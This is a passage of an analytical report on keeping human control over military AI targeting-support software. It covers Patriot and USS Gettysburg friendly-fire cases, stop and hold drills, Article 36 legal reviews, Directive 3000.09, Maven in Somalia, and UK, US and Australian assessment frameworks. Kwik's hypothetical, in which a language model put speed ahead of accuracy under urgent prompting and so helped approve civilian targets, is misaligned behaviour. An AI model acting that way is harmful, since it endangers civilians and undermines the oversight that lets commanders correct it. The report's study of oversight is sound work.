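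The second shootdown happened despite a new safeguard. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the Patriot system, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that commanders wanted a second look before any launch after the loss of the Tornado. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18.

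The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for failing to terminate the engagement, since Patriot crews can abort a missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged the F/A-18. His objection is reasonable, because people have no reason to abort a launch they believe is correct.

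The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq, where Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The board called for more operator control, but an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the operators' skills for tracking everything else in the air.

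A targeting cell usually has more time than a Patriot crew, and its software may have no connection to a weapon. Still, the invented cell works like Patriot's manual mode until the officer approves a strike. After that it works like the automatic mode, because a broken radio or a missed call lets the strike go ahead. If the firing unit had to obtain a final confirmation shortly before launch, these failures would prevent the strike instead, but some valid strikes would be lost.

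### Commitments on disengagement and deactivation

Governments have made commitments about stopping military AI systems, mostly in general terms. The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* of 2023 is not legally binding. Vergun reported in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* that 47 states had endorsed it. An early version, quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, called for states to engineer their systems so that people could disengage or deactivate them if they showed unintended behaviour. The final text is weaker because it calls for "appropriate safeguards" against failures and mentions disengaging or deactivating a system only as an example.

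NATO's 2021 AI strategy has a similar principle called governability. AI applications must allow appropriate interaction between people and machines. People must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system when it behaves in unintended ways. NATO restated its principles in 2024, and its *Alliance Digital Strategy* (2026) still commits the alliance to responsible use. US Directive 3000.09 has a comparable requirement for autonomous weapons.

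The Declaration covers software that only advises, because its definition of AI includes generating recommendations and tasks that "remain purely in the digital realm". But switching off such software is a less effective remedy than switching off a weapon before it fires, because the software's earlier advice stays in circulation. Halfway through a shift, the invented cell's reviewers have passed about 100 nominations, of which on average one is wrong if the reviewers accept 20 percent of wrong advice and reject 10 percent of right advice. Those nominations are now in planners' lists and perhaps in the firing units' own computers. The commander therefore also needs to be able to recall them, using a log of every target that depended on the system and confirmation from each recipient that it has stopped work on those targets.

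"Unintended behaviour" is also too narrow a trigger because, as the reports about Minab suggest, software can rank bad records as its designers intended. A command's own rule should allow people to suspend a system whenever its output is unreliable, whatever the cause.

Disengagement may be the more useful of the two ideas for advisory software if it means withdrawing the system from one task. The cell could stop accepting the software's nominations of buildings but keep using it to find vehicles. The designers have to build in this option. An operator who can only switch off the whole system may keep it running when part of it is faulty because the rest is useful.

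### Rank, quotas and blame

People with the authority to stop an attack sometimes do not use it. One night in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea, having mistaken them for enemy missiles. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the Navy's investigation. The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an anti-ship missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain did not order anyone to hold or cease fire. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

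When USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18, some people called for a ceasefire, but others ignored or did not hear them, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A senior Navy officer partly blamed a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning colleagues who firmly challenge a mistake. The crew on duty also did not know that the ship's identification system was faulty. According to Task & Purpose, investigators found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stepped in and stopped the second shot. The shots came about a minute apart, so stepping in would have been hard for anyone who had not practised it. Such accidents have continued, and Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that an American aircraft brought down an F-16 in December 2026 and that Kuwaiti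 air defences had shot down three American F-15Es in March.

Rank makes objecting harder, because a junior analyst who stops a strike contradicts the officer who approved it. Bode adds that people tend to prefer action to inaction (action bias). Quotas also discourage people from stopping a strike.

Someone who stops a strike is also more likely to be blamed for a mistake than credited for a good decision. If the target escapes, the loss is obvious, but if the strike would have hit a school, nobody may ever confirm that the objection was right. A command can partly correct this imbalance by investigating the targets of stopped strikes and telling the crew what it found.

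A strict hierarchy can still protect people who object. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied American aircraft carriers in the 1980s and found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could suspend flight operations without asking a superior. The Navy did not punish sailors who suspended operations wrongly, and it often publicly praised those who were right. A targeting cell could adopt the same rule, letting any member place a hold and only the commander or the authorising officer lift it.

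Staff also need a way to report problems outside their own chain of command. After the Gettysburg incident, a third party posted squadron members' accounts of the shootdown on social media. Investigators attributed the unauthorised disclosures to the aircrew's frustration that nobody was acting to prevent another shootdown. An assessor can ask staff, anonymously, whom they would tell about a loss of control and what they think would happen to them if they did.

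### Intervention drills

Drills can show whether a crew is able to stop a strike. The AutoPractices Project recommends testing the means of intervention in conditions close to those of real use, and also in unusual cases. For the invented cell, a series of drills could work as follows:

1. Disconnect the weapons and agree on unmistakable wording. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* recounts a 1992 exercise aboard the carrier USS Saratoga in which a crew took an exercise order for a real one. They fired two live missiles, which hit a Turkish destroyer and killed five of its crew.
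2. Introduce a reason to stop without warning. Vary when it arrives within the 20 minutes and who sees it first.
3. Record when somebody notices, when somebody decides, when the order arrives and when the firing unit confirms that it will not launch.
4. Make some drills harder. The radio fails, the authorising officer is away from the desk, or a colonel remarks that the target is important. If the success rate falls when the colonel speaks, rank is part of the problem.
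5. Include false alarms, such as an old report that looks new, and count the valid strikes that the crew stops.
6. Test the other powers. Plant several errors with one cause and see whether anyone suspends the whole class, then make the cell work a full shift without the software.

The two main results are the success rate and the time to stop. The success rate has to include drills in which nobody noticed the problem. If the crew stops 14 of 20 strikes, in nine minutes on average, that average leaves out the six strikes that went ahead and makes the crew look faster than it is. The assessor should instead report how many of all 20 strikes the crew stopped within five, ten and fifteen minutes. As with seeded errors, a perfect score in a few dozen drills would not rule out occasional failures.

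Being good at drills also does not guarantee that a crew can stop a strike well. The Army's inquiry criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. The Army has since added cases like the 2003 shootdowns to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Assessors should therefore include some scenarios that the crew has never practised.

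### The cost of making it easy to stop

Officers may reasonably object that making a system easy to stop will cause missions to fail and people to die. Patriot's record also supports this objection. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to engage on their own, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to obtain permission, so in Hawley's view the decision removed Patriot from combat. Until then, Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused any damage. There were no more missiles to engage after the decision, but another one could have killed many people while the crew waited for permission.

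The right balance depends on the target, and the reasoning behind the confidence threshold applies here too. If *q* is the probability that an approved target is wrong, *F* the cost of striking a wrong target and *D* the cost of delaying a valid strike, a hold is worthwhile when

*q* > *D* / (*D* + *F*).

For a fuel depot that will still be there tomorrow, the harm from delay, *D*, is small. If a wrong strike is 99 times as bad as the delay, a 1 percent chance that the strike is wrong is enough to justify a hold. For a rocket launcher about to fire on a barracks, the delay may be as bad as a wrong strike, so that chance has to exceed 50 percent. Nobody will do this calculation during a shift, but a commander can use it to set rules in advance. Anyone might be allowed to hold a strike on a fixed target, while only the authorising officer or the firing unit's commander could hold one on an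 immediate threat.

Holding strikes also loses fewer valid targets than cancelling them. Suppose staff in the invented cell hold ten approved strikes in a shift. Two of the targets turn out to be wrong, and one of the eight valid targets escapes during the delay, which has the same effect as rejecting correct advice. Many commanders would accept losing one depot to avoid two wrong strikes, but they might not accept losing a launcher that fired an hour later.

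Each hold could go automatically to the commander after ten minutes, so that no one can block a strike indefinitely by doing nothing. Ten minutes is too long when soldiers under fire need artillery support, so the commander has to write exceptions for such cases before the shift begins. The drills should test whether the crew applies the exceptions only to those cases.

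## Legal review before deployment and after changes

Most states have a treaty duty to check a new weapon before anyone uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state may not field the weapon if every use would be prohibited, and must restrict it accordingly if only some uses would be.

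More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews, according to a 2019 estimate cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026). Others may also do so, since states usually keep their reviews secret. The protocol does not prescribe a procedure, so a standing committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander can carry out the review. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could judge a complex AI system without technical experts.

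The United States and Israel never joined the protocol, but both review new weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Israel praises reviews but does not call them obligatory. Buchan argues that every state still has a narrower duty to review weapons, because the Geneva Conventions require states to ensure respect for humanitarian law, which they can hardly do without checking a weapon before they field it.

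### Whether Article 36 covers decision support

The protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method", so states and scholars have proposed their own tests. The table applies three of these tests, all discussed by Buchan, to the invented strike-planning cell.

| Test | What it covers | The cell's nomination software |
|---|---|---|
| Direct damage (a 1979 US Army definition of a weapon system) | A weapon and those of its components that directly injure or damage | Outside |
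| Integral element (the Netherlands and Switzerland) | Components critical to a weapon, such as a missile's targeting sensor | Probably outside, because an officer's approval comes between the nomination and the launch |
| Offensive capability (a common definition of a means of warfare) | Equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack | Inside |

Buchan favours the test of offensive capability. He concludes that Israel's Lavender, "Where's Daddy?" and Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets, are means of warfare even though people make the final decisions. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not qualify. A post on the ICRC's blog (2022) goes further and calls for reviews of "technologies of warfare" in general, on the grounds that unarmed technology can shape what a military can do as much as its weapons can.

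The opposing argument is that software which only proposes targets harms nobody until a person acts on its output. A broad reading of the review requirement could also cover weather forecasts and fuel spreadsheets, because they too affect a force's ability to attack. These are fair points about the requirement's scope, but they are weak reasons to exempt a system that supplies nearly all the targets a cell strikes. A workable rule would require review if a wrong output could put a civilian or a civilian building on the target list. That rule would cover the cell's software but not the fuel spreadsheet.

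The test a state chooses affects which systems it reviews. Denmark reviews "all weapons, weapons systems and delivery systems", while the United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not other means of warfare. The Pentagon's long-held position that Maven is not a weapon therefore affects whether its lawyers have to review it.

### US Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets out American policy on autonomy in weapons. It replaced a 2012 version. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a decision flowchart and a working group to advise developers, but imposed no major new limits.

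Under the directive, three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must normally approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Outsiders rarely learn the result, and a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

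Most decision-support systems fall outside this procedure because the directive covers weapon systems. Even a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, is normally exempt from the senior review. In the invented cell, people formally select every target, so the software would not need the three officials' approval, even though it filters 5,000 detections down to the 240 that people see.

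On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

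CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should cover the software that selects targets and directs weapons, but its proposal is ambiguous about whether the directive would cover decision support. The suggested definition covers any agent that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", which would still exclude the invented cell. But the paper also says the directive would then cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include the cell.

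In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Legal review matters more if vendors can no longer set narrower limits by contract, because more then depends on how the department's lawyers decide what is lawful.

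### What a weapons review examines

A reviewer typically asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can aim it at military targets. Buchan says the evidence a reviewer has to understand includes test results, technical specifications, likely effects and, for AI, how the developers trained the system. He warns that a good test record may be "more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain why the system performed well.

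Almost any decision-support system could pass a legal review of the product alone, because somebody could use it lawfully. The invented cell's software makes 12 errors a shift, but a crew with enough time and independent evidence could catch them. Whether the actual crew will catch them depends on its workload, how much wrong advice it accepts and its power to stop a strike. These factors are not properties of the software, so a review of the product alone will miss them.

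Article 36 does not require such a narrow review. Lawyers commonly assess a weapon by its normal expected use, and if the cell expects to handle 40 nominations an hour with six reviewers, that is its normal use. Reviewers can also attach conditions to their approval, which a command then writes into its operating procedures. For the invented cell, these could be:

- at most 20 nominations an hour while six reviewers are on duty, and fewer if anyone is absent;
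- no strike on a building unless a source outside the target database has confirmed its use within the past 30 days;
- a hold that any reviewer can place, which the cell tests every month in a drill.

The lawyers need the results of the workload, seeded-error and intervention trials to set conditions for human review. Without those results, they can require "adequate human review" but can't specify how many people the crew needs to do it.

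### Relying on the system when taking precautions

Approval of a system does not determine how far an officer may trust it in a particular strike. The law requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Blanchard and Bruun say that both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems raise the question of how much of that verification planners may leave to software.

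Commanders have long relied on information they cannot check themselves, such as radar tracks and analysts' reports. The legal test is whether they acted reasonably given the information available at the time. Relying on a system's output as one source can therefore be reasonable if testers have found the system accurate in similar conditions, but it may be unreasonable once a commander has grounds for doubt. Suppose the officer in the invented cell has read that 30 percent of the system's nominations of converted buildings are wrong. Approving a strike on a building with a ten-year-old record, without any outside check, would ignore a known risk.

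This standard could reward ignorance. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a research paper from the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, Kwik (2025) writes that a decision-maker who did not know of a risk lacked the guilty mind that criminal liability requires, even if the risk was technically knowable. He assumes that commanders act in good faith, and notes that they must take active steps to reduce uncertainty where feasible. A signed assessment is a stronger safeguard than an assumption of good faith, because commanders who have signed a page of error rates cannot easily claim that they did not know about them.

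### Kwik's iterative assessment

Kwik is mainly concerned with failures that nobody could have found in advance. In one of his hypothetical cases, officers use a language model to help analyse targets. Under pressure, they phrase their questions urgently, and the model responds by putting speed ahead of accuracy. After a month, an outside organisation reports that many of the approved targets were civilian. Nobody had modified the software, so a rule requiring a new review only after modifications would not apply. Kwik calls this change in what people knew about the system an "epistemic transformation".

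His proposal combines repeated legal review with assessment during deployment. In practice, it would work like this:

1. Lawyers review the system before deployment and issue a provisional approval, which they expect to revise.
2. The system logs its inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct a failure.
3. After strikes, the unit investigates harm to civilians as well as whether it destroyed the target.
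4. Units share their reports with each other and with higher headquarters, because one error may look like an accident until another unit reports the same thing.
5. Commanders respond at once, without waiting for a complete explanation. They might restrict the system, collect more intelligence before each use or suspend it.
6. The lawyers use the reports to revise the approval, and any new restriction takes effect immediately.

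The fifth step requires commanders to act on the broadest plausible explanation. In another of Kwik's cases, drones misidentify civilians because of a pattern on traditional clothing, but the commanders know only that the victims were local people. Keeping the drones away from all local civilians is a reasonable response, while keeping them away only from people in distinctive clothing relies on a guess about the cause. Kwik recommends suspending the language model until it has been tested further, even if engineers find the cause, because a model that detects urgency may also react to anger or enthusiasm.

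The fourth step, sharing reports, can save many lives. Suppose one database flaw leads the invented cell to strike wrongly nominated buildings, and investigators identify one in 50 of these errors. If someone recognises the pattern after three identified errors, the cell will by then have made 150 wrong strikes on average. Four cells with the same flaw that do not share reports will make a total of 600. If they pool their reports, the total falls to 150, and if investigators also identify one error in ten, it falls to 30.

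Thirty wrong strikes would still do terrible harm, and Kwik accepts that his method cannot prevent the first accidents. The method also depends on collecting data after strikes, which armed forces often neglect. He cites research by Hathaway and Khan, who found that American data collection was under-resourced and rarely accounted for civilian harm. Kwik presents his framework as best practice and does not claim that existing law requires it.

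Buchan argues for a narrower legal duty, under which a state must repeat a review when a weapon changes materially or when the state's legal obligations change, but need not review the weapon continuously. Belgium's procedure goes further by requiring a new evaluation whenever relevant new information emerges, which would cover the language-model case. Australia also plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons into their time in service. An assessor need not wait for this legal disagreement to be resolved, because a command can adopt a stricter rule than the law requires.

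### When to repeat an assessment

An assessment's results may no longer hold once the software, its data, the crew, the place or the pace changes. A serious error is also a reason to reassess, because it shows that something in the original assessment was wrong or missing. For the invented cell, the triggers could be:

| Trigger | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
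| Model update | The error rate, the scores and the reviewers' trust can all change | Accuracy tests for each type of target, then the seeded-error trial |
| New data source | It may contain new errors, or feed both the nomination and the map used to check it | Tracing each source to its origin |
| New theatre | Buildings, weather and enemy deception differ | Accuracy tests on local data |
| Higher tempo | At 25 nominations an hour instead of 20, utilisation rises from 83 to 104 percent | The workload trial at the new rate |
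| Changed staffing | With five reviewers, utilisation reaches 100 percent, and newcomers may accept more wrong advice | The workload and seeded-error trials and the intervention drills, with the new crew |
| Serious error | The assessment missed a failure or underestimated it | An investigation of the cause, while the commander suspends that class of targets |

Directive 3000.09 has a similar list for autonomous weapons. A variant of a weapon that has passed the senior review needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those approved. The list omits tempo and staffing, so halving the number of reviewers would not trigger a new review even if the directive applied to decision support.

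The word "substantially" creates another gap, because small changes add up. Suppose the cell's software gets an update every 90 days, each update raises the error rate by half a percentage point, and the rule ignores changes of less than one point. After four updates, the error rate will have risen from 5 to 7 percent without a new assessment. Comparing each update with the last fully assessed version, rather than with the previous update, would catch this. A full assessment at a fixed interval would also catch gradual changes in the crew's habits, which update logs don't record.

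### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Project Maven

Evidence from real operations could show whether AI decision-support systems increase or reduce civilian harm, but little of it is public. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published in November 2026 by the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, is one of the few attempts to find such evidence. It uses Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia, where Project Maven arrived in December 2017. Maven then consisted of computer vision models and was far simpler than today's Maven Smart System.

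Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars recorded 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the following two years. The share of strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

Much of the increase in deaths corresponds to the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to more strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of harmful strikes could also be due to chance. If it rose from 9 strikes in 64 to about 31 in 153, a difference that large would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

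The rules for strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened this standard and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. Because the Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used Maven, nobody outside can separate Maven's effect from the others. The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the timing, and the article acknowledges the other factors.

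These problems do not show that Maven was harmless either. One of its purposes was to find more targets, so it may have led to some of the additional strikes. An analysis that compared only deaths per strike would miss that effect, even if those strikes killed more people than any loss of accuracy did. The study also reports no evidence that AI reduced harm. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the published summary of its response contains no figures.

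Shabibi also describes the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. During the raid, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were friends driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, so a test of its detection accuracy would have counted this as a success. An investigator would need to know what else the commander saw and how long the commander took to decide, which a record could show.

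### Records for a better test

A better test would need the following records for every strike, and for every nomination that people rejected:

- whether software proposed the target, which version it was and what score it gave;
- who reviewed the nomination, for how long and with what other evidence;
- the rules of engagement in force, the rank of the approving officer, and the type and location of the target;
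- the harm to civilians, as judged by investigators who do not know whether the strike involved AI.

With such records, analysts could compare units that received the software with similar units that had not yet received it. Suppose the share of strikes harming civilians rose from 14 to 20 percent in units with the software and from 14 to 19 percent in units without it, after a change in the rules that affected both. Analysts who looked only at the units with the software would attribute the whole six-point increase to it, while those who compared the two groups would attribute only one point to it. Analysts should also compare total deaths, in case the software leads to more strikes.

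To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 14 to 20 percent, a study needs about 600 strikes in each group, but the Somalia records contain only 217 in total. Pooling several theatres would help, but public information is becoming scarcer. US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

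A military can best make such a comparison before it deploys a system, because once every unit has the software, no units without it remain to compare. If the military cannot equip every unit at once, it can choose at random which units go first and start keeping the same records in every unit.

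## Assessment models used by defence ministries

Several governments have published models for assessing military AI. The three described here differ most in how binding they are. This matters because a proper trial of a strike-planning cell takes staff, time and a commander who will act on the results, so few units will run one unless required to. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released its Responsible AI Toolkit in 2023. Britain's Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* in 2024, usually called JSP 936 after its number in the ministry's series of policy manuals. Australian defence scientists published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* in 2021.

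| | US toolkit | UK JSP 936 | Australian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who completes it | Project staff, if they choose to | The project team, overseen by a senior officer | Project staff, and the contractor on high-risk projects |
| At what stage | Throughout the system's life | From the outset, and again after material changes | During design and purchase |
| What it covers | Risks to five ethical principles | Five ethical principles, safety, security and human factors | Responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability |
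| What evidence it calls for | Written concerns, plans to reduce them and a log | Hazard analysis, independent test data and auditable annual statements | A checklist, a risk matrix and, for high-risk projects, an assurance plan |
| Who can refuse deployment | Nobody under the toolkit itself | Officials or ministers, depending on the risk rating | Nobody under the method itself |
| What is public | The toolkit, but not completed assessments | The directive and a summary of the annual statements | The method, but not completed assessments |

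### The American toolkit

Staff who use the American toolkit work through six steps, whose initials spell SHIELD. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* lists them as setting foundations, honing operationalisations, improving and innovating, evaluating status, logging for traceability, and detecting problems through continuous monitoring. During these steps, staff write "Statements of Concern", which are short factual descriptions of a risk, and plan how to reduce each risk. A statement for the invented strike-planning cell could read: "Reviewers check nominations against a map that draws on the same database." A companion guide lists social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability risks for staff to consider.

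The toolkit is meant to put into practice the five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Two of them directly concern human control. One requires personnel to exercise appropriate judgement and care, and the other requires that they be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The office launched a version for generative AI on 11 December 2024, according to the CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). This version is relevant to Maven's language models, but the office wrote it for the leaders of AI projects, who don't decide how many reviewers work a night shift.

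Like hazard analysis, both versions depend on what the team already knows or suspects. The process is also voluntary, so a team in a hurry can skip it.

### Britain's JSP 936

JSP 936 is at least partly binding on ministry staff, with "must" marking a requirement and "should" marking recommended practice. Teams must analyse how they divide functions between people and AI, and show that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. Where AI advises an operator, teams should, but need not, identify alternative sources of information and where those sources come from. For important or risky decisions, a subject-matter expert should make additional checks on the output. If the Minab strike happened as officials have described it, the reviewers lacked an independent source of information.

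The directive's cover note softens the compulsory parts too, describing the document as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". It says that teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

The ministry keeps no list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. It holds that compliance depends on how a system carries out a task, and that a team can probably find a responsible way to deliver almost any concept. This is reasonable up to a point, since the same nomination software may be safe with twelve reviewers and dangerous with two. Without such a list, however, any refusal has to come from the approval process.

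That process starts with a risk rating. The highest risks go to the ministry's second permanent under-secretary (a senior civil servant) or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Moderate and minor risks stay within the organisation that runs the project. The organisation must halt development or deployment if severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present. It must also withdraw an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds.

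Teams rate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". In a targeting cell, the main safeguard is human review. If the invented cell's team assumes that reviewers catch every wrong nomination, the residual risk is zero wrong approvals. If reviewers accept 20 percent of wrong advice, it is 2.4 wrong approvals a shift, and if their map uses the same faulty database, it is 7.2. The rating that determines who must approve the system therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured yet. An optimistic guess also keeps the decision inside the organisation that wants the system. The ministry could fix this by requiring teams to use the upper limit from a seeded-error trial.

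Another provision lets teams argue that AI is no riskier than the people or software it replaces. The invented cell could produce at most 72 nominations a shift by hand. If 5 percent of those were wrong, reviewers would face 3.6 wrong nominations a shift, compared with 12 at the same error rate with the AI software. A team that compares only error rates would miss this more than threefold increase.

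The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is the first public account of how JSP 936 works in practice. Seventeen organisations, including the Army and the UK Hydrographic Office, had each appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who submits an annual statement. These officers set up governance but do not test or certify systems. The ministry called its implementation "formative" and said the biggest challenge was the shortage of qualified people. The report does not give the number of systems that were assessed, sent to ministers or halted. It urges action on "the report's recommendations", but the published text lists none.

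Outsiders also cannot check the method that teams use to rate risks. *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of AI ethics cards made with the ministry's laboratory, says that the ethical risk assessment toolkit in Part 2 of JSP 936 is not available to the general public.

JSP 936 still appears to be the main British framework in late 2026. The Ministry of Defence promised to review it at least every two years, so a review was due in November, but the ministry does not appear to have published a new edition by early December.

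### JSP 936 applied to the invented cell

A conscientious team could apply the directive to the invented cell as follows:

1. Identify everyone the system affects, including people near the targets, and assess the effect on each group. The team might discover that nobody in the command records harm to civilians.
2. Define the operating context and test the software across it, including realistic edge cases. With enough old records in the test data, this would reveal the 30 percent error rate for converted buildings.
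3. Analyse the division of functions. This would show that a contractor sets the filter that drops 4,760 detections, and that reviewers cannot change it.
4. Trace the alternative sources of information. The team would find that the map and the target record share a database. This step is a "should", so a team under pressure can leave it out.
5. Rate the residual risk and send the system to the right level for approval.
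6. Monitor performance in use, and withdraw the system if it goes outside acceptable bounds.

Such an assessment would find most of the faults in the software and many of those in the division of labour. It could still miss that the six reviewers are busy 83 percent of the time, or that they accept a fifth of the wrong advice they receive. JSP 936 refers teams to a separate human-factors policy, which might lead them to study workload, but notes that this policy does not specifically address AI. JSP 936 also recommends training to help users calibrate their trust in a system, but does not require anyone to measure whether the training worked.

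The directive covers withdrawing a whole system but includes no test of cancelling a single strike. A team could comply fully and still not learn that the authorising officer can act only on news that arrives in the first six of the 20 minutes before launch.

### Australia's method and NATO's standard

The Australian method grew out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra. Kate Devitt, Michael Gan, Jason Scholz and Robert Bolia arranged 20 topics under five questions, such as who is responsible for the AI and how people control it. They offered three tools. Staff use a checklist to describe the military context, the decisions the AI supports and how it works with human operators. A risk matrix lists an action, a deadline and a responsible person for each problem. For high-risk projects, the contractor also writes a legal and ethical assurance plan.

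The checklist is short enough for a small project to finish, and it covers the division of tasks early, when changes are still cheap. De-escalation is one of the 20 topics, which is unusual in models of this kind, but staff have no test for it. The method has no official force, as the published report includes a disclaimer that it does not represent the Australian government's views.

NATO has principles but no public assessment procedure comparable to these. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in February 2023 and hoped to finish that year. In November 2024 JSP 936 still described the standard as under development, and NATO does not appear to have published it since. A common standard would be useful because one ally's target nominations can end up on another's target list. However, certifying the software would not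 assess the crew using it, and neither does a legal review of the product alone.

### How the models score

The scores below rate the models' public texts. A 2 means the text prescribes a specific analysis of the subject, a 1 means it discusses the subject in general terms, and a 0 means it omits the subject.

| Subject | US toolkit | UK JSP 936 | Australian method | NATO principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
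| Division of tasks | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Workload | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reliance on advice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Failure modes | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Escalation risk | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Authority and ability to stop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The American scores are the least certain because teams choose their own assessments from a large modular set. JSP 936 covers harm to people very broadly but gets a 0 for escalation, because a well-aimed strike can widen a war without breaching any of the document's principles.

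No model gets a 2 for workload, reliance or the ability to stop, probably because the ministries built these models around projects that develop or buy AI. A project team can test the software, but it often doesn't know who will staff the cell, how fast they will have to work or who will command them. By the time somebody knows, the project team may have moved on. A ministry could close much of this gap by requiring a second assessment from the command that receives the system.

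### American policy since 2025

American policy has moved towards faster deployment since the Pentagon wrote its toolkit. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing by about half. In January 2026 he issued a memorandum directing the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, as quoted in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026). In it he set a goal of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their public release and provided for waivers of non-statutory requirements. He also described moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend.

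The CDAO lists the generative-AI toolkit among its official resources, but the listing does not make its use mandatory. Directive 3000.09 hardly addresses decision support, and its update is overdue. No public American rule therefore clearly requires the tests that the hypothetical cell needs, though individual commands may run them anyway.

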